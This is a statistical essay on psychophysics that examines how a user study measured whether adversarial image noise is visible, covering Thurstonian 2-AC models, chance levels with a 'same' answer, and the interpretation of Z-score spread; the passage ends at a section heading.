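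### Adding a "same" answer to the model

*Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol* describes a version of Thurstone's model for 2AFC with a "no-difference" option. It has a second parameter, τ (tau), which is how far apart two sensations must be before the observer picks one of the images. With a perturbed image and its original, the model gives

probability of picking the perturbed image = Φ((d′ − τ)/√2)

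probability of picking the original = Φ((−d′ − τ)/√2)

and the remaining answers are "same". If τ is zero, nobody answers "same" and the first formula is the ordinary one for 2AFC.

The Z-scores in the face study therefore correspond roughly to (d′ − τ)/√2. They fall when the noise is harder to see or when volunteers are more reluctant to pick an image. A single Z-score combines these two effects, but they can be separated using the counts of all three answers.

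Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff (2023), in the *R-companion to* that paper, work through an example with ten answers, of which six favour one item, two favour the other and two are "no difference". The model gives a d′ of 0.77 and a τ of 0.42. Counting the two "no difference" answers as failures would give an accuracy of 60% and a d′ of only 0.36. Ten answers are far too few for a precise estimate (the 95% confidence interval for d′ runs from −0.27 to 1.86), but the example shows how much the method of counting matters. The example's 60% accuracy is close to the 60.8% that Xu and colleagues found at 8/255.

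The uncertainty is greater at 4/255, where 65% of the answers were wrong. If volunteers had picked the original on 35% of trials and answered "same" on 30%, d′ would be zero. If they had picked the original on only 5% and answered "same" on 60%, d′ would be 0.89, and the model would predict 74% accuracy in 2AFC. Accuracy in the three-choice task is 35% in both cases, so the Z-score from the pooled answers is also the same, −0.39.

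Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk advise against offering a "no preference" answer when researchers use ordinary Case V software. They simulated 10,000 experiments in which observers gave this answer whenever a difference was too small, and counted each such answer as half a vote for each side. The confidence intervals became narrower, but the estimated distances were consistently too small. Counting every "same" answer as a failure lowers the Z-score further than half-votes do. In the example with 60% "same" answers, the Z-score is −0.39 when they count as failures and would be +0.39 with half-votes.

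Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk write that removing the bias from half-votes would require modelling how often people choose "no preference" when there is no difference, which would in turn require their answers to identical pairs. The model with τ can be fitted without such pairs, but only by assuming that observers need the same size of difference to pick either image and that both sensations vary equally. Identical pairs would help to check those assumptions.

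### No common scale for the budgets

Volunteers compared each perturbed photograph only with its original, never with a version made at another of the three budgets (4/255, 8/255 and 16/255). Xu and colleagues then converted the result for each budget separately and didn't fit one scale to all three, so the data can't be used to test whether the distances add up as Case V requires. The *ColorPeel* study has a similar limitation, because observers never compared the rival methods with each other.

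The counts of all three answers would still have allowed a joint analysis. Christensen and colleagues demonstrate one on an invented study of women and men. They fit one τ to everybody and a separate d′ to each group, and get a d′ of 0.79 for women and 1.24 for men. They then test whether a single τ is adequate and find no evidence against it. With budgets in place of groups, the same method would estimate each budget's distance from the original and test whether volunteers used the "same" answer consistently across budgets.

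### Zero is not one third

Xu and colleagues compare the accuracy at 4/255 with one third, the score of someone who chooses evenly among three answers. But a Z-score of zero corresponds to an accuracy of 50%. The Z-score of one third is

Φ⁻¹(1/3) ≈ −0.43

They therefore judge the same result against two different benchmarks. The −0.39 at 4/255 is only 0.04 above the Z-score for one third, but its negative sign isn't evidence of guessing. An accuracy of 45%, well above one third, would also give a negative Z-score (−0.13). Whether one third is the right benchmark depends on how often people who see no difference answer "same".

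The mismatch matters more at 8/255. The Z-score of 0.28 is 0.71 above the chance level of −0.43, and the accuracy of 60.8% is nearly twice the one third expected from guessing. Xu and colleagues take the Z-score's closeness to zero as a sign that volunteers were at threshold. The word "threshold" can still be defended because the accuracy is not far below 67%, the midpoint between one third and 100%, but that argument does not depend on the Z-score being near zero.

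### One measurement in two columns

The Z-scores and error rates come from the same correct answers, so a low error rate has to come with a high Z-score, just as a high temperature in Celsius is also high in Fahrenheit. Neither independently supports the other, although Xu and colleagues describe them as "complementary evidence" and use them that way.

Any fault in the answers affects both columns. If some volunteers had clicked "same" to finish sooner, the error rate would have risen and the mean Z-score would have fallen. The two figures would still have agreed, and both would have made the noise look less visible than it was. The standard deviation, however, describes differences between volunteers that the pooled error rate does not show.

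Separate evidence would require other data. Pairs of identical images would show how volunteers answer when there is no difference to see, and a second test without the "same" answer would show whether they could pick the perturbed image when forced to choose.

### The rise with the budget

The increase in accuracy doesn't depend on the Z-scores or on where their zero lies. Volunteers gave about 273 correct answers out of 780 at 4/255, 474 at 8/255 and 689 at 16/255. People who see no difference can expect to be right at most half the time, by always picking an image instead of answering "same". The accuracies of 60.8% and 88.3% are well above that limit, so at least some volunteers could see the noise at 8/255 and most could at 16/255.

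The differences between the Z-scores may also be more useful than the Z-scores themselves, because τ cancels out of them if it was the same at every budget. The pooled accuracies then give a rise in d′ of about 0.93 from 4/255 to 8/255 and another 1.30 from 8/255 to 16/255. These figures are too high if volunteers became more willing to pick an image once the noise was obvious. That could easily happen if they saw each budget in a separate block, and Xu and colleagues don't describe the order of the trials.

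At 4/255 the accuracy is below 50%, so we can't use the same reasoning to conclude that volunteers saw the noise, but we can't conclude that they missed it either. In Redgrave and Czajka's survey, people flagged most of the bird photographs at this budget. The attack and the photographs were different, but the result is a reason not to assume that noise at 4/255 is always invisible.

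## What chance performance means when there are three answers

Xu and colleagues took chance performance to be one third, which would be correct if a study showed three images and one of them was perturbed. But their study showed two images and offered "same" as a third answer, so people who saw no difference could score anything from 0% to 50%.

### Three images, one of them perturbed

Suppose each trial shows an original photograph twice and its perturbed version once, with the perturbed version equally likely to be in any of the three positions. Observers who see no difference still have to pick an image. They will be right a third of the time on average, even if they always pick the one on the left.

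The researcher can ask which of three images is the noisiest or which is the odd one out. Chance is one third either way, but people who can see a difference score much higher when they look for the noisiest. The table shows the accuracy that Christensen's formulas give for both tasks, with 2AFC for comparison.

| d′ | 2AFC | Noisiest of three | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 33% |
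| 0.5 | 64% | 48% | 36% |
| 1 | 76% | 63% | 42% |
| 2 | 92% | 87% | 60% |

An observer who looks for the noisiest image is right whenever the perturbed image produces the strongest of the three sensations. If that sensation has strength z, measured from the average sensation of an original, each original produces a weaker one with probability Φ(z), and both do with probability Φ(z)². Averaging over all possible values of z gives

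accuracy for the noisiest of three = ∫ φ(z − d′) Φ(z)² dz

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve.

An observer who looks for the odd one out doesn't know whether it will be noisier or cleaner than the other two. The usual assumption is that this observer finds the two closest sensations and picks the remaining image. Suppose the two originals produce sensations of 0 and 1.2, and the perturbed image produces 1.5. An observer looking for the noisiest image correctly picks the perturbed one. But 1.2 and 1.5 are the closest pair, so an observer looking for the odd one out picks the original at 0.

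This makes the odd-one-out task a poor test for faint noise. At a d′ of 0.5, an observer would be right 36% of the time, which is easy to mistake for guessing, although the same observer would be right 64% of the time in 2AFC. Even at a d′ of 1, a study would need about 200 trials to have an 80% chance of showing that accuracy is above one third, compared with about 16 trials if it asked for the noisiest image.

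As in a duo-trio test, observers don't need to know what the perturbation looks like, which could be useful for attacks that shift colours or bend edges instead of adding grain.

### People who fail one test and pass the other

Researchers who study taste and smell use the same two tasks, and the gap in performance between them became known as the "paradox of discriminatory nondiscriminators". Many people who seem to be nondiscriminators because they can't find the odd sample can still pick the strongest of the same three samples.

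This is only a paradox if people either detect a difference or guess. In that case, the share of trials on which they detect it would be

(accuracy − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

At a d′ of 1, people score 42% when picking the odd one out and 63% when picking the strongest. These scores imply that they detect the difference on 13% and 45% of trials, respectively, which can't both be true for the same people and samples.

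The Dutch psychologist Jan Frijters resolved the paradox by working out the decision rule for each task. *Obituary* (2022), a tribute to him in *Chemical Senses*, explains that picking the strongest sample is easier because people know in which direction the target differs. The same three sensations can therefore give a wrong answer under one rule and a right answer under the other. At a d′ of 1, the target produces the strongest sensation in 46% of the trials where the odd-one-out rule gives a wrong answer. If the samples didn't differ, that figure would be 25%.

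*Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics* (Frijters, 1980) tested the explanation with smells. Eighteen employees of a poultry research institute sniffed three paper strips per trial, two with the same concentration of a fragrance chemical and one with a different concentration. On separate occasions, they had to pick either the odd strip, the strongest strip or the weakest strip.

When one concentration was about three times the other, two groups of nine found the odd strip on 59% and 56% of trials. The participants correctly picked the strongest strip on 78% of trials and the weakest on 72%. Converting each score with the formula for its own task gives a d′ of 1.94 and 1.75 for the odd strip, 1.55 for the strongest and 1.32 for the weakest. The odd-one-out task therefore no longer looks less sensitive, and its d′ values are higher here despite its lower percentages. Each estimate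 comes from only 54 answers, so it is imprecise. Across six concentrations, d′ rose at about the same rate under all three instructions, although an experiment with 18 people could have missed a modest difference.

Ignoring the decision rule can lead to wrong conclusions about people. In earlier experiments, people who tasted two samples of distilled water and one of tap water preferred the tap water more consistently than they identified it as the odd one out. Some researchers concluded that judgements of liking are more sensitive than judgements of difference. Geelhoed, MacRae and Ennis (1994), in *Preference gives more consistent judgments than oddity*, repeated the experiment and added preference tasks that required the same decision rule as the odd-one-out task. In those tasks, the advantage of preference disappeared. A model in which everyone had the same d′ and a quarter of the people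 preferred distilled water fitted all the results well.

### Two images and a "same" answer

When there are two images, "same" is not a third place where the perturbed image could be. If every pair differs, "same" is always wrong, and people who see no difference and say so every time will score 0%. Let s be the share of trials on which such people answer "same". If they pick an image at random on the rest, then

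accuracy without seeing any difference = (1 − s) / 2

This is 50% for someone who never answers "same" and 0% for someone who always does. It equals one third only if s is one third, and nothing in the study's design ensures that.

Formulas for three images give misleading results when one of the three answers is "same". Entering 35% into the formula for picking the noisiest of three images gives a d′ of 0.06, which would mean people saw practically nothing. In that model, an accuracy below one third can only happen by chance, so Christensen's software sets d′ to zero. With a "same" answer, a very low accuracy may instead come from people's reluctance to pick an image.

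*IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) is an extreme example. Its attack, also called IAP, changes only a square patch covering 14% of the image, with no limit on how much each pixel value changes. The study compared it with an older method, MPGD, which changes each value in a patch by at most 16/255. Twenty-eight participants, all with a background in machine learning, each saw ten pairs of images from each attack. They could answer that the left image was altered, that the right one was, that both were clean or that both were altered. The last two answers were never correct, because every pair contained one clean image and one altered image.

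Participants correctly identified the altered image in 94.5% of the MPGD pairs and 4.2% of the IAP pairs. Choosing evenly among the four answers would give a score of 25%, far above 4.2%. The low IAP score makes sense if people answer "both clean" when nothing looks wrong.

The gap between the attacks is convincing because the same people judged both, and their MPGD results show that they were paying attention and were willing to pick an image. But the 4.2% for IAP, about 12 correct answers out of 280, does not establish that they saw nothing in those images. Its meaning depends on how often they picked the clean image by mistake. If they made 12 such mistakes, their right and wrong picks would balance, as expected from guessing. If they made only three, they would have picked the altered image four times as often as the clean one.

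The MPGD images may also have affected the answers. After seeing several with obvious patches, participants could have come to expect obvious alterations and dismissed fainter signs in the IAP images.

### Separating what people see from how they answer

The 2-AC model from *Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol* separates d′ from τ, the difference in sensation that people need before they pick an image. With a d′ of 1 and a τ of 0.5, for example, an observer would pick the perturbed image on 64% of trials, pick the original on 14% and answer "same" on 22%.

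Christensen and colleagues show how to work backwards from the answers to the two numbers. Let "right" be the share of trials on which people pick the perturbed image, and "wrong" the share on which they pick the original. Their calculation then simplifies to

d′ = (Φ⁻¹(right) − Φ⁻¹(wrong)) / √2

τ = −(Φ⁻¹(right) + Φ⁻¹(wrong)) / √2

The formula for d′ resembles the one for the labelling task, with wrong picks in place of false alarms.

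In the first of the previous section's two invented studies with 35% accuracy, people are wrong as often as they are right, so both Z-scores are −0.385. Therefore d′ is zero and τ is 0.77/√2, or 0.54.

In the second, people are wrong on 5% of trials, which has a Z-score of −1.645. The two Z-scores differ by 1.26, which gives a d′ of 0.89, and their sum is −2.03, which gives a τ of 1.44.

The table includes both studies and three other ways of reaching 35%. The last column shows how often, under the model, the same people would answer "same" if the two images were identical, calculated as 2Φ(τ/√2) − 1.

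| Right | Wrong | "Same" | d′ | τ | Predicted 2AFC accuracy | "Same" to identical pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 35% | 30% | 0 | 0.54 | 50% | 30% |
| 35% | 20% | 45% | 0.32 | 0.87 | 59% | 46% |
| 35% | 10% | 55% | 0.63 | 1.18 | 67% | 60% |
| 35% | 5% | 60% | 0.89 | 1.44 | 74% | 69% |
| 35% | 1% | 64% | 1.37 | 1.92 | 83% | 82% |

An accuracy of 35% is therefore compatible with seeing nothing and with seeing quite a lot. The same average could also come from two very different groups. If 35 people in 100 saw the noise every time and the other 65 always answered "same", accuracy would be 35%, and nobody would have made a wrong pick.

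Readers who don't trust the model can compare the number of right and wrong picks. As long as the study randomises which side the perturbed image is on, people who see no difference can't favour it, however often they answer "same". In 100 trials of the second invented study, people would pick an image 40 times and be right 35 times. People who were guessing would get 35 or more of 40 picks right less than once in a million attempts. In 100 trials of the first study, people would pick an image 70 times and be right 35 times, as expected from guessing.

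This comparison uses only the trials on which people picked an image. If they answer "same" 95% of the time, a study with 300 trials has about 15 picks to analyse, and a real ability to see the noise could easily go undetected.

### What identical pairs add

Equal numbers of right and wrong picks don't prove that people saw no difference, because, as in 2AFC, they may not know what to look for. Suppose people are right on 30% of the differing pairs, wrong on 30% and answer "same" to 40%. The formula gives a d′ of zero. But if they answer "same" to 80% of identical pairs, they must be noticing a difference in many of the differing pairs. The researcher can't tell this without including identical pairs in the study.

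Researchers also can't assume that people will answer "same" whenever they see no difference. In *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014) say it is well established that many people report a preference between two identical samples even when they can answer "no preference". The share who do this can vary between product categories. One proposal was to set a standard share for each category and compare new results with it, but Christensen and colleagues found that this test gives too many false positives unless the standard comes from a very large sample. A study of image noise should include enough identical pairs of its own, because a rate measured with different photographs and instructions could be wrong.

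In the 2-AC model, small differences in how often people answer "same" are hard to detect. In the second invented study, people would answer "same" to 69% of identical pairs and 60% of differing ones. A study would need about 440 trials of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, while 100 trials are enough for the 35 right picks and 5 wrong ones to be clear evidence. Identical pairs are therefore most useful when people may not know what the perturbation looks like.

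Bi, Lee and O'Mahony (2015), in *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test*, fit d′ and τ to the answers from both kinds of pair, which they call test pairs and placebo pairs. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, use placebo pairs to identify people who avoid the "no preference" answer so that researchers can remove them. Removing them from a study of invisibility would be a mistake, because observers who always pick an image are in effect doing 2AFC, and their picks are the best evidence of whether anyone can find the noise.

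A study can also use pairs of identical images to measure the preference for one position that Landy describes. Frijters included 324 trials in which all three scented strips had the same concentration. When participants had to pick the strongest, they chose the first strip 46 times out of 108 and the last only 22 times. He attributes this to the nose adapting to the smell.

A study can restore one third as the chance level by using identical images in a third of its pairs and putting the perturbed image on the left in another third and on the right in the rest. People who see no difference and always answer "same" will be right on the identical pairs, which are one third of the total. If they never answer "same" and guess between left and right, they will be right on average for half of the other two thirds, which is also one third. Any mixture of these habits gives the same average. A score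 of one third still doesn't prove that people saw nothing, because someone who sees faint noise but cautiously answers "same" every time will get the same score.

A paper should let readers check for chance performance by reporting how many times people answered "left", "right" and "same" at each noise budget. It should give these counts separately for pairs with the perturbed image on the left, pairs with it on the right, and identical pairs, which makes nine counts per budget. The software described in RDocumentation's *twoAC* needs only three of them to estimate d′ and τ: the picks of one item, the picks of the other and the "no difference" answers. Counts for each participant would also show whether a few people saw the noise while most did not.

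### Forced guessing or a third answer

Researchers can avoid these complications by removing the third answer and telling people to guess. Some think forced guessing tires participants and adds random answers to the data. For example, the organisers of a test for the JPEG XS image format added a third answer to the 29170-2 standard's forced-choice procedure to reduce stress and fatigue, but they presented no evidence that it does.

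*Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods* (Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues, 2023) compared questions with two answers to questions that also allowed "not sure". The study used pictures of dots instead of photographs, because a lightly compressed photograph can look better than the original, which makes the right answer unclear. Online workers saw an image with 300 dots next to one with between 302 and 340, and were asked which had more. Each worker did 40 comparisons in each format. The analysis covered 235 of the 254 participants and excluded those who failed trap questions or skipped too many trials.

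Workers reported slightly less mental demand when they could answer "not sure" (a median of 75 out of 100, compared with 77.5 under forced guessing), but their median overall workload score was the same. Jenadeleh and colleagues counted each "not sure" as half a right answer and fitted a curve to the results to find the threshold, which is the number of extra dots workers needed to be right 75% of the time. The threshold was 25.18 dots with forced guessing and 27.10 with the "not sure" answer. When "not sure" was allowed, the curve fitted the data better and accuracy followed the number of dots more closely. Jenadeleh and colleagues recommend the third answer on these grounds, but leave open which threshold is more accurate.

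The evidence for a better fit is weaker than its reported effect size suggests. Jenadeleh and colleagues call the difference between the thresholds huge, based on an effect size of 2.29. They calculated it by repeatedly resampling the participants, and the spread of such samples measures the uncertainty of an estimate, so the thresholds differ by about 2.3 standard errors. The difference is only 8% in dots. For the improvement in fit, they report an effect size of 0.98. If they calculated it the same way, the improvement is about one standard error and could easily be luck.

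In their study, when the images differed by only two dots, workers were right 210 times, wrong 190 times and "not sure" 64 times. They could hardly tell the images apart, but they chose "not sure" on just 14% of trials, and 45% of their answers were right, far more than one third. Dutta and Zhang's participants, who may have seen just as little in the IAP images, scored 4.2%. The wording of the third answer probably contributed to this difference, since choosing "not sure" means admitting ignorance, while "both clean" is a judgement about the images.

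The counts also suggest that unsure people can know more than they realise. Across all comparisons, workers gave 6,695 right answers out of 9,332 when they had to guess. When "not sure" was available, they gave 6,092 right answers and chose "not sure" 931 times. If the option didn't affect their other answers, forcing them to guess turned those 931 into 603 right answers, or 65%. Counting "not sure" as half right assumes 50%, which would explain why the threshold came out higher. The 65% is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from about 52% to 77% even if all answers are independent. People may also have tried harder when they couldn't opt out.

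García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2019), in *The Do's and Don'ts of Psychophysical Methods for Interpretability of Psychometric Functions*, argue against forced guessing. They point out that the standard theory of 2AFC does not account for undecided observers, although researchers routinely tell people to guess when undecided. Gustav Fechner, who founded the experimental study of sensation in the 19th century, first required people to choose, then discarded those experiments and from then on allowed "undecided" answers, counting each as half right and half wrong. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana reject this too, because both forced guessing and Fechner's scoring make people look less sensitive to differences than they are.

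Their alternative is the *indecision model*, in which an observer subtracts the sensation of the first image from that of the second and compares the difference with two boundaries. The observer picks the first image if the difference is below the lower boundary, picks the second if it is above the upper one, and is undecided if it falls in between. The 2-AC model is the special case in which the boundaries are −τ and τ. In the indecision model, the boundaries can be asymmetric around zero, for example if someone needs less evidence to say "left" than "right". García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana therefore advise researchers to offer an "equal" answer, record the position of each image and analyse the positions separately.

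The models also differ on what happens when undecided people have to choose. In the 2-AC calculation they follow whatever faint difference they sense, while in the indecision model they guess. For the people who were right on 35% of trials, wrong on 5% and answered "same" on 60%, the 2-AC calculation predicts 74% accuracy in 2AFC. The indecision model predicts 35% plus half of 60%, or 65%, if they guess evenly. Both predictions are well above chance, but the 9-point difference shows how much converting three answers to two depends on the model.

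An earlier paper by García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (2017), compares the answer formats in simulations. Estimates were most accurate with three answers, less accurate with "same" or "different", and least accurate with 2AFC. However, the simulated observers followed the indecision model, so the result depends on that model being right. They were also very hesitant, with boundaries between two and four standard deviations from zero, which would make them undecided on at least 84% of identical pairs. The workers in the dot experiment said "not sure" on only 14% of trials even when the images were almost equal, so a third answer would improve estimates much less for people like them.

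Forced guessing is still the safer test of the claim that nobody can find a perturbation, because its chance level doesn't depend on how cautious people are. A third answer is more useful for finding out when people start to report a difference. A study can collect both by letting people answer "same" and then asking them to guess anyway. The first answers give the counts for the 2-AC model, and adding the guesses gives an ordinary 2AFC score. If the guesses that follow a "same" answer are right reliably more than half the time, people detected something they did not report.

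## What the spread of Z-scores shows

Volunteers who are equally good at a task still get different scores on a short test. With 30 pairs per volunteer, luck alone should produce a standard deviation of 0.23 to 0.30 in their Z-scores. Xu and colleagues treat this standard deviation as a measure of agreement, so they read the low values at 4/255 and 16/255 (0.25 and 0.29) as consensus and the higher one at 8/255 (0.34) as mixed perception.

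### Four kinds of spread

In Thurstone's model, σ is the standard deviation of the sensations. Researchers choose its value to fix the unit of the scale, so a reported standard deviation of 0.25 is not an estimate of σ.

The standard deviation of Z-scores across volunteers measures how much scores vary from person to person. Some of that variation comes from differences in eyesight, screens and answering habits, and some from chance.

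The standard error of the mean shows how precisely the study estimates the volunteers' mean Z-score. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of volunteers, which gives 0.05, 0.07 and 0.06 for the three budgets. At 4/255, the 95% confidence interval for the mean Z-score runs from about −0.49 to −0.29, and at 8/255 from 0.14 to 0.42. Testing more volunteers would narrow these intervals but wouldn't reduce the differences between volunteers.

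Photographs also differ in how easily people can see noise in them. *Validated Intraclass Correlation Statistics to Test Item Performance Models* (2010) splits each measurement into an average, a person effect, an item effect and random error. Averaging over n people divides the variance of the person effect and of the random error by n, but leaves the variance of the item effect unchanged. All 26 volunteers judged the same 30 pairs at each budget, so an unusually easy set of photographs would have raised everyone's score, and the standard error would not account for this.

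The choice of pairs could matter more than the choice of volunteers. If the pairs' difficulty had a standard deviation of 0.5 on the Z-score scale, the average difficulty of 30 randomly chosen pairs would have a standard error of about 0.09, and adding volunteers would not reduce it. The 30 pairs also show only ten people, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

### How much spread comes from luck

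Suppose every volunteer has the same probability p of being right on every pair. The share of correct answers out of 30 then has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/30). To convert this to Z-scores, we need to know how much the Z-score changes when the share changes slightly. The slope of Φ at a point is the height of the normal curve there, written φ, and the inverse function Φ⁻¹ has the reciprocal slope. This gives

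expected standard deviation ≈ √(p(1−p)/30) / φ(Φ⁻¹(p))

Linander (2018), in *Analyzing Product and Individual Differences in Sensory Discrimination Testing*, uses the same reasoning to get the standard error of d′.

At 4/255, p is 0.35 and the share of correct answers has a standard deviation of 0.087. Dividing that by the height of the standard normal curve at −0.39, which is 0.370, gives a standard deviation of about 0.24 for the Z-score. Even among equally able volunteers, about three quarters would get between 8 and 13 pairs right, which corresponds to Z-scores from −0.62 to −0.17.

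Psychologists have the same problem with reaction times. In *Are There Reliable Qualitative Individual Difference in Cognition?*, Rouder and Haaf (2021) consider the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word that may name a different colour. They calculate that even with 100 trials per condition, people's measured effects would vary by about 28 milliseconds if everyone were identical. The average effect is only about 50 milliseconds, so some people will seem to have a reversed effect by chance.

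### The three standard deviations in the face study

The table compares the figures from Xu and colleagues with the spread expected from chance. Variances from independent sources add, so the last column is the square root of the difference between the two squared figures.

| Noise budget | Accuracy | Expected from luck | Reported | Left for real differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 35.0% | 0.24 | 0.25 | under 0.1 |
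| 8/255 | 60.8% | 0.23 | 0.34 | about 0.25 |
| 16/255 | 88.3% | 0.30 | 0.29 | none |

Only the middle budget, 8/255, shows clear signs that volunteers differed in ability. If all 26 were equally able, the standard deviation of their Z-scores would fall between about 0.17 and 0.30 in 95% of studies and would reach the observed 0.34 in fewer than 1%. With a real spread of 0.25, volunteers one standard deviation below and above the average would be right on 51% and 70% of pairs in the long run.

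The volunteers need not differ in eyesight, though, because the Z-scores also depend on how readily people answer "same". Two volunteers with a d′ of 1 would both score 76% in 2AFC. In the 2-AC model, one with a τ of 0.25 answers "same" on 11% of trials and is right on 70%, while one with a τ of 0.95 answers "same" on 40% and is right on 51%. Differences in τ could therefore account for all of the extra spread.

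The volunteers may still have differed from one another at the other two budgets, 4/255 and 16/255. A standard deviation based on 26 people is imprecise, and the reported figures are compatible with real spreads of up to about 0.25 at both. The real spread could even have been about 0.2 at all three budgets.

A low standard deviation also doesn't show that the volunteers agreed about the images. If everyone at 4/255 had answered at random, with a 35% chance of being right on each pair, their answers would have matched only by coincidence, yet the standard deviation would have been about 0.24. It would have been zero if they had all got the same pairs right and the same pairs wrong. To measure agreement, researchers have to compare the volunteers' answers pair by pair.

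The standard deviation of the Z-scores also depends on how many pairs each volunteer judges. For equally able volunteers at 4/255, it would be roughly 0.4 if each judged 10 pairs and 0.07 if each judged 300, even though the volunteers would be no more unanimous in the longer test.

The standard deviation can also be low when one observer sees the noise. Suppose 25 volunteers at 4/255 are right 34% of the time and one is right 60% of the time, a rate nobody could sustain by guessing between two images. The expected standard deviation rises only from 0.24 to 0.27, well within the normal variation for a group of this size.

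### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats all pairs at a given budget as equally difficult. If some are easier than others and everyone judges the same pairs, luck produces less spread than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where everyone gets the easy pairs right and the hard ones wrong, luck produces no spread.

Suppose volunteers at 4/255 had a 60% chance of being right on half the pairs and a 10% chance on the other half. Average accuracy would still be 35%, but the expected standard deviation would fall from 0.24 to 0.20. The reported 0.25 would then leave a real spread of 0.15 between people. Differences in difficulty between photographs can only lower the expected values in the table, so the volunteers may have differed more than it indicates.

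Z-scores can spread out more when a volunteer's answers depend on each other, even if all volunteers are equally likely to notice the noise in the first place. For example, a volunteer who notices the noise on one photograph of a face may look in the same place on the next two photographs of that person, which can produce a run of correct answers.

The formula also treats Φ⁻¹ as a straight line near p. With 30 trials, this approximation works well in the middle of the scale but less well near 0% and 100%.

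### Spread near a perfect score

Near the top of the scale, a single answer can change a Z-score a lot. Getting 19 of 30 pairs right instead of 18 raises it by 0.09, while getting 29 right instead of 28 raises it by 0.33. Getting all 30 right makes it infinite, and at a perturbation size of 16/255 there is nearly an even chance that at least one of 26 equally able volunteers will do so.

The standard deviation then depends on how the analyst handles that one person. If nobody has a perfect score, equally able volunteers should have a mean Z-score of about 1.23 and a standard deviation of about 0.30, close to the reported 1.23 and 0.29. If one volunteer has a perfect score and the analyst moves half a vote to the losing side, that person's Z-score becomes 2.13 and the standard deviation about 0.34, the same as the "high" figure at 8/255. If the software caps accuracy at 99.9%, the person's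 Z-score is 3.09 and the standard deviation is about 0.47. Leaving the person out would keep the standard deviation near 0.30 but would discard the best score.

An easy test also makes real differences between people hard to detect. People with true Z-scores of 1.5 and 2.5 are right 93% and 99% of the time, or on about 28 and 30 pairs out of 30. Those counts are too close to tell the two people apart reliably, even though their Z-scores differ by 1, which is four times the real spread estimated at 8/255.

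### Individual scores with intervals

A better report would start with each volunteer's score and a confidence interval. A volunteer who gets 24 of 30 pairs right has an accuracy of 80%, with a 95% interval from 61% to 92%. In Z-scores, that is 0.84, with an interval from 0.29 to 1.43. A perfect score can be reported the same way, since 30 out of 30 has an accuracy interval from 88% to 100%.

*Thurstonian Models for Sensory Discrimination*, Christensen and Brockhoff's manual for the R package *sensR*, describes functions that calculate such intervals for d′ in several forced-choice tasks. The package can also fit a *beta-binomial* model, which lets the probability of a right answer vary from person to person, and test whether the scores vary more than expected by chance.

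In one example in the manual, 30 people each did ten 2AFC trials. Their scores range from 1 to 10 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 2.6. If everyone had the group's average accuracy of 69%, chance alone would give a standard deviation of 1.5. These people clearly differ from one another, so an average would describe them poorly.

Individual scores still exaggerate the differences, since the highest scorers tend to be both better than average and lucky. Rouder and Mehrvarz (2026) address this in *Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition* with a *hierarchical model*, which estimates each person's ability and the spread of abilities in the group at the same time. The model moves every score towards the group average, and moves it further when more of the spread comes from luck.

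At 8/255, slightly over half of the variance between volunteers appears to reflect real differences, so the estimate for one volunteer should be about halfway between that person's Z-score and the average. A volunteer who scored 24 out of 30 would have an estimated Z-score of about 0.58 instead of 0.84, or 72% accuracy instead of 80%. At 4/255, only about an eighth of the variance appears to reflect real differences, so nearly everyone's estimated accuracy would be close to 35%.

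Rouder and Mehrvarz tested the method on simulated data for 50 people, with 30 trials each. They estimated how long an image had to stay visible to each person before a second image replaced it. The model's estimates missed the true values by 4.1 milliseconds on average, compared with 5.0 for ordinary averages. Thirty trials were enough to distinguish many of the simulated people, but the simulation left out fatigue, learning and lapses of attention. It also adjusted the difficulty to suit each person, which provides more information than using a fixed set of photographs at one noise budget.

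### Separating people from photographs

Linander builds individual differences into Thurstone's model directly. In her data, 25 people compared eight skin products with a control product and chose the one with more of a given quality, such as stickiness. Her *Thurstonian mixed model* is

probability that person j chooses product i = Φ((μ + αᵢ + bⱼ)/√2)

Here μ is the average distance between the products and the control, αᵢ is how far product i departs from that average, and bⱼ is how far person j does. All three are in units of d′. The model treats αᵢ as a *fixed effect*, a separate number for each product. It treats bⱼ as a *random effect*, assuming that the people are sampled from a population in which b is normally distributed with mean zero. The standard deviation of b is the real spread between people, excluding chance variation.

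People differed reliably on six of the eight qualities that Linander analysed, but not on thickness or absorption. The estimated distances between products and the control were generally larger once the model accounted for these differences, because combining people with different Z-scores moves the overall percentage towards 50%.

The model can also include a term for each combination of person and product, in case people disagree about particular products. Linander found no reliable evidence of such disagreement for any quality. But in her simulations of a study of similar size, the test detected it only 42% of the time when its variance equaled that of people's overall tendencies, and 94% of the time when its variance was twice that. A study with 26 volunteers could likewise find no reliable differences between people even if real differences exist.

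For the face study, noise budgets would replace products, and photographs would need their own random effect. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains that researchers usually want their conclusions to apply beyond the items they tested, so they should treat the items as a sample too. Random effects for people and items are *crossed* when people respond to many of the same items, as the volunteers did here. The model can then separate the two effects, because a hard photograph lowers many people's scores and a weak observer does badly on many photographs.

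Differences between items and differences between participants can both be substantial. In *Something's different*, an experiment on detection accuracy, items accounted for 17% of the variation and participants for 19%. The standard deviation of participants' scores would not have shown the variation between items.

In a task that offers a "same" answer, a mixed model of right and wrong answers would still fail to separate eyesight from caution. But the answers have a natural order, from picking the original, through "same", to picking the perturbed image. Christensen and Brockhoff provide a function that converts the estimates of a regression model for ordered answers into d′ and τ. Researchers could add random effects for people and photographs to such a model and, with enough trials, let τ as well as d′ vary between people. This requires the individual answers, with a record of who gave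 each one and to which pair. For the face study, that would be 2,340 answers across the three budgets.

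## When a study can conclude that a perturbation is invisible

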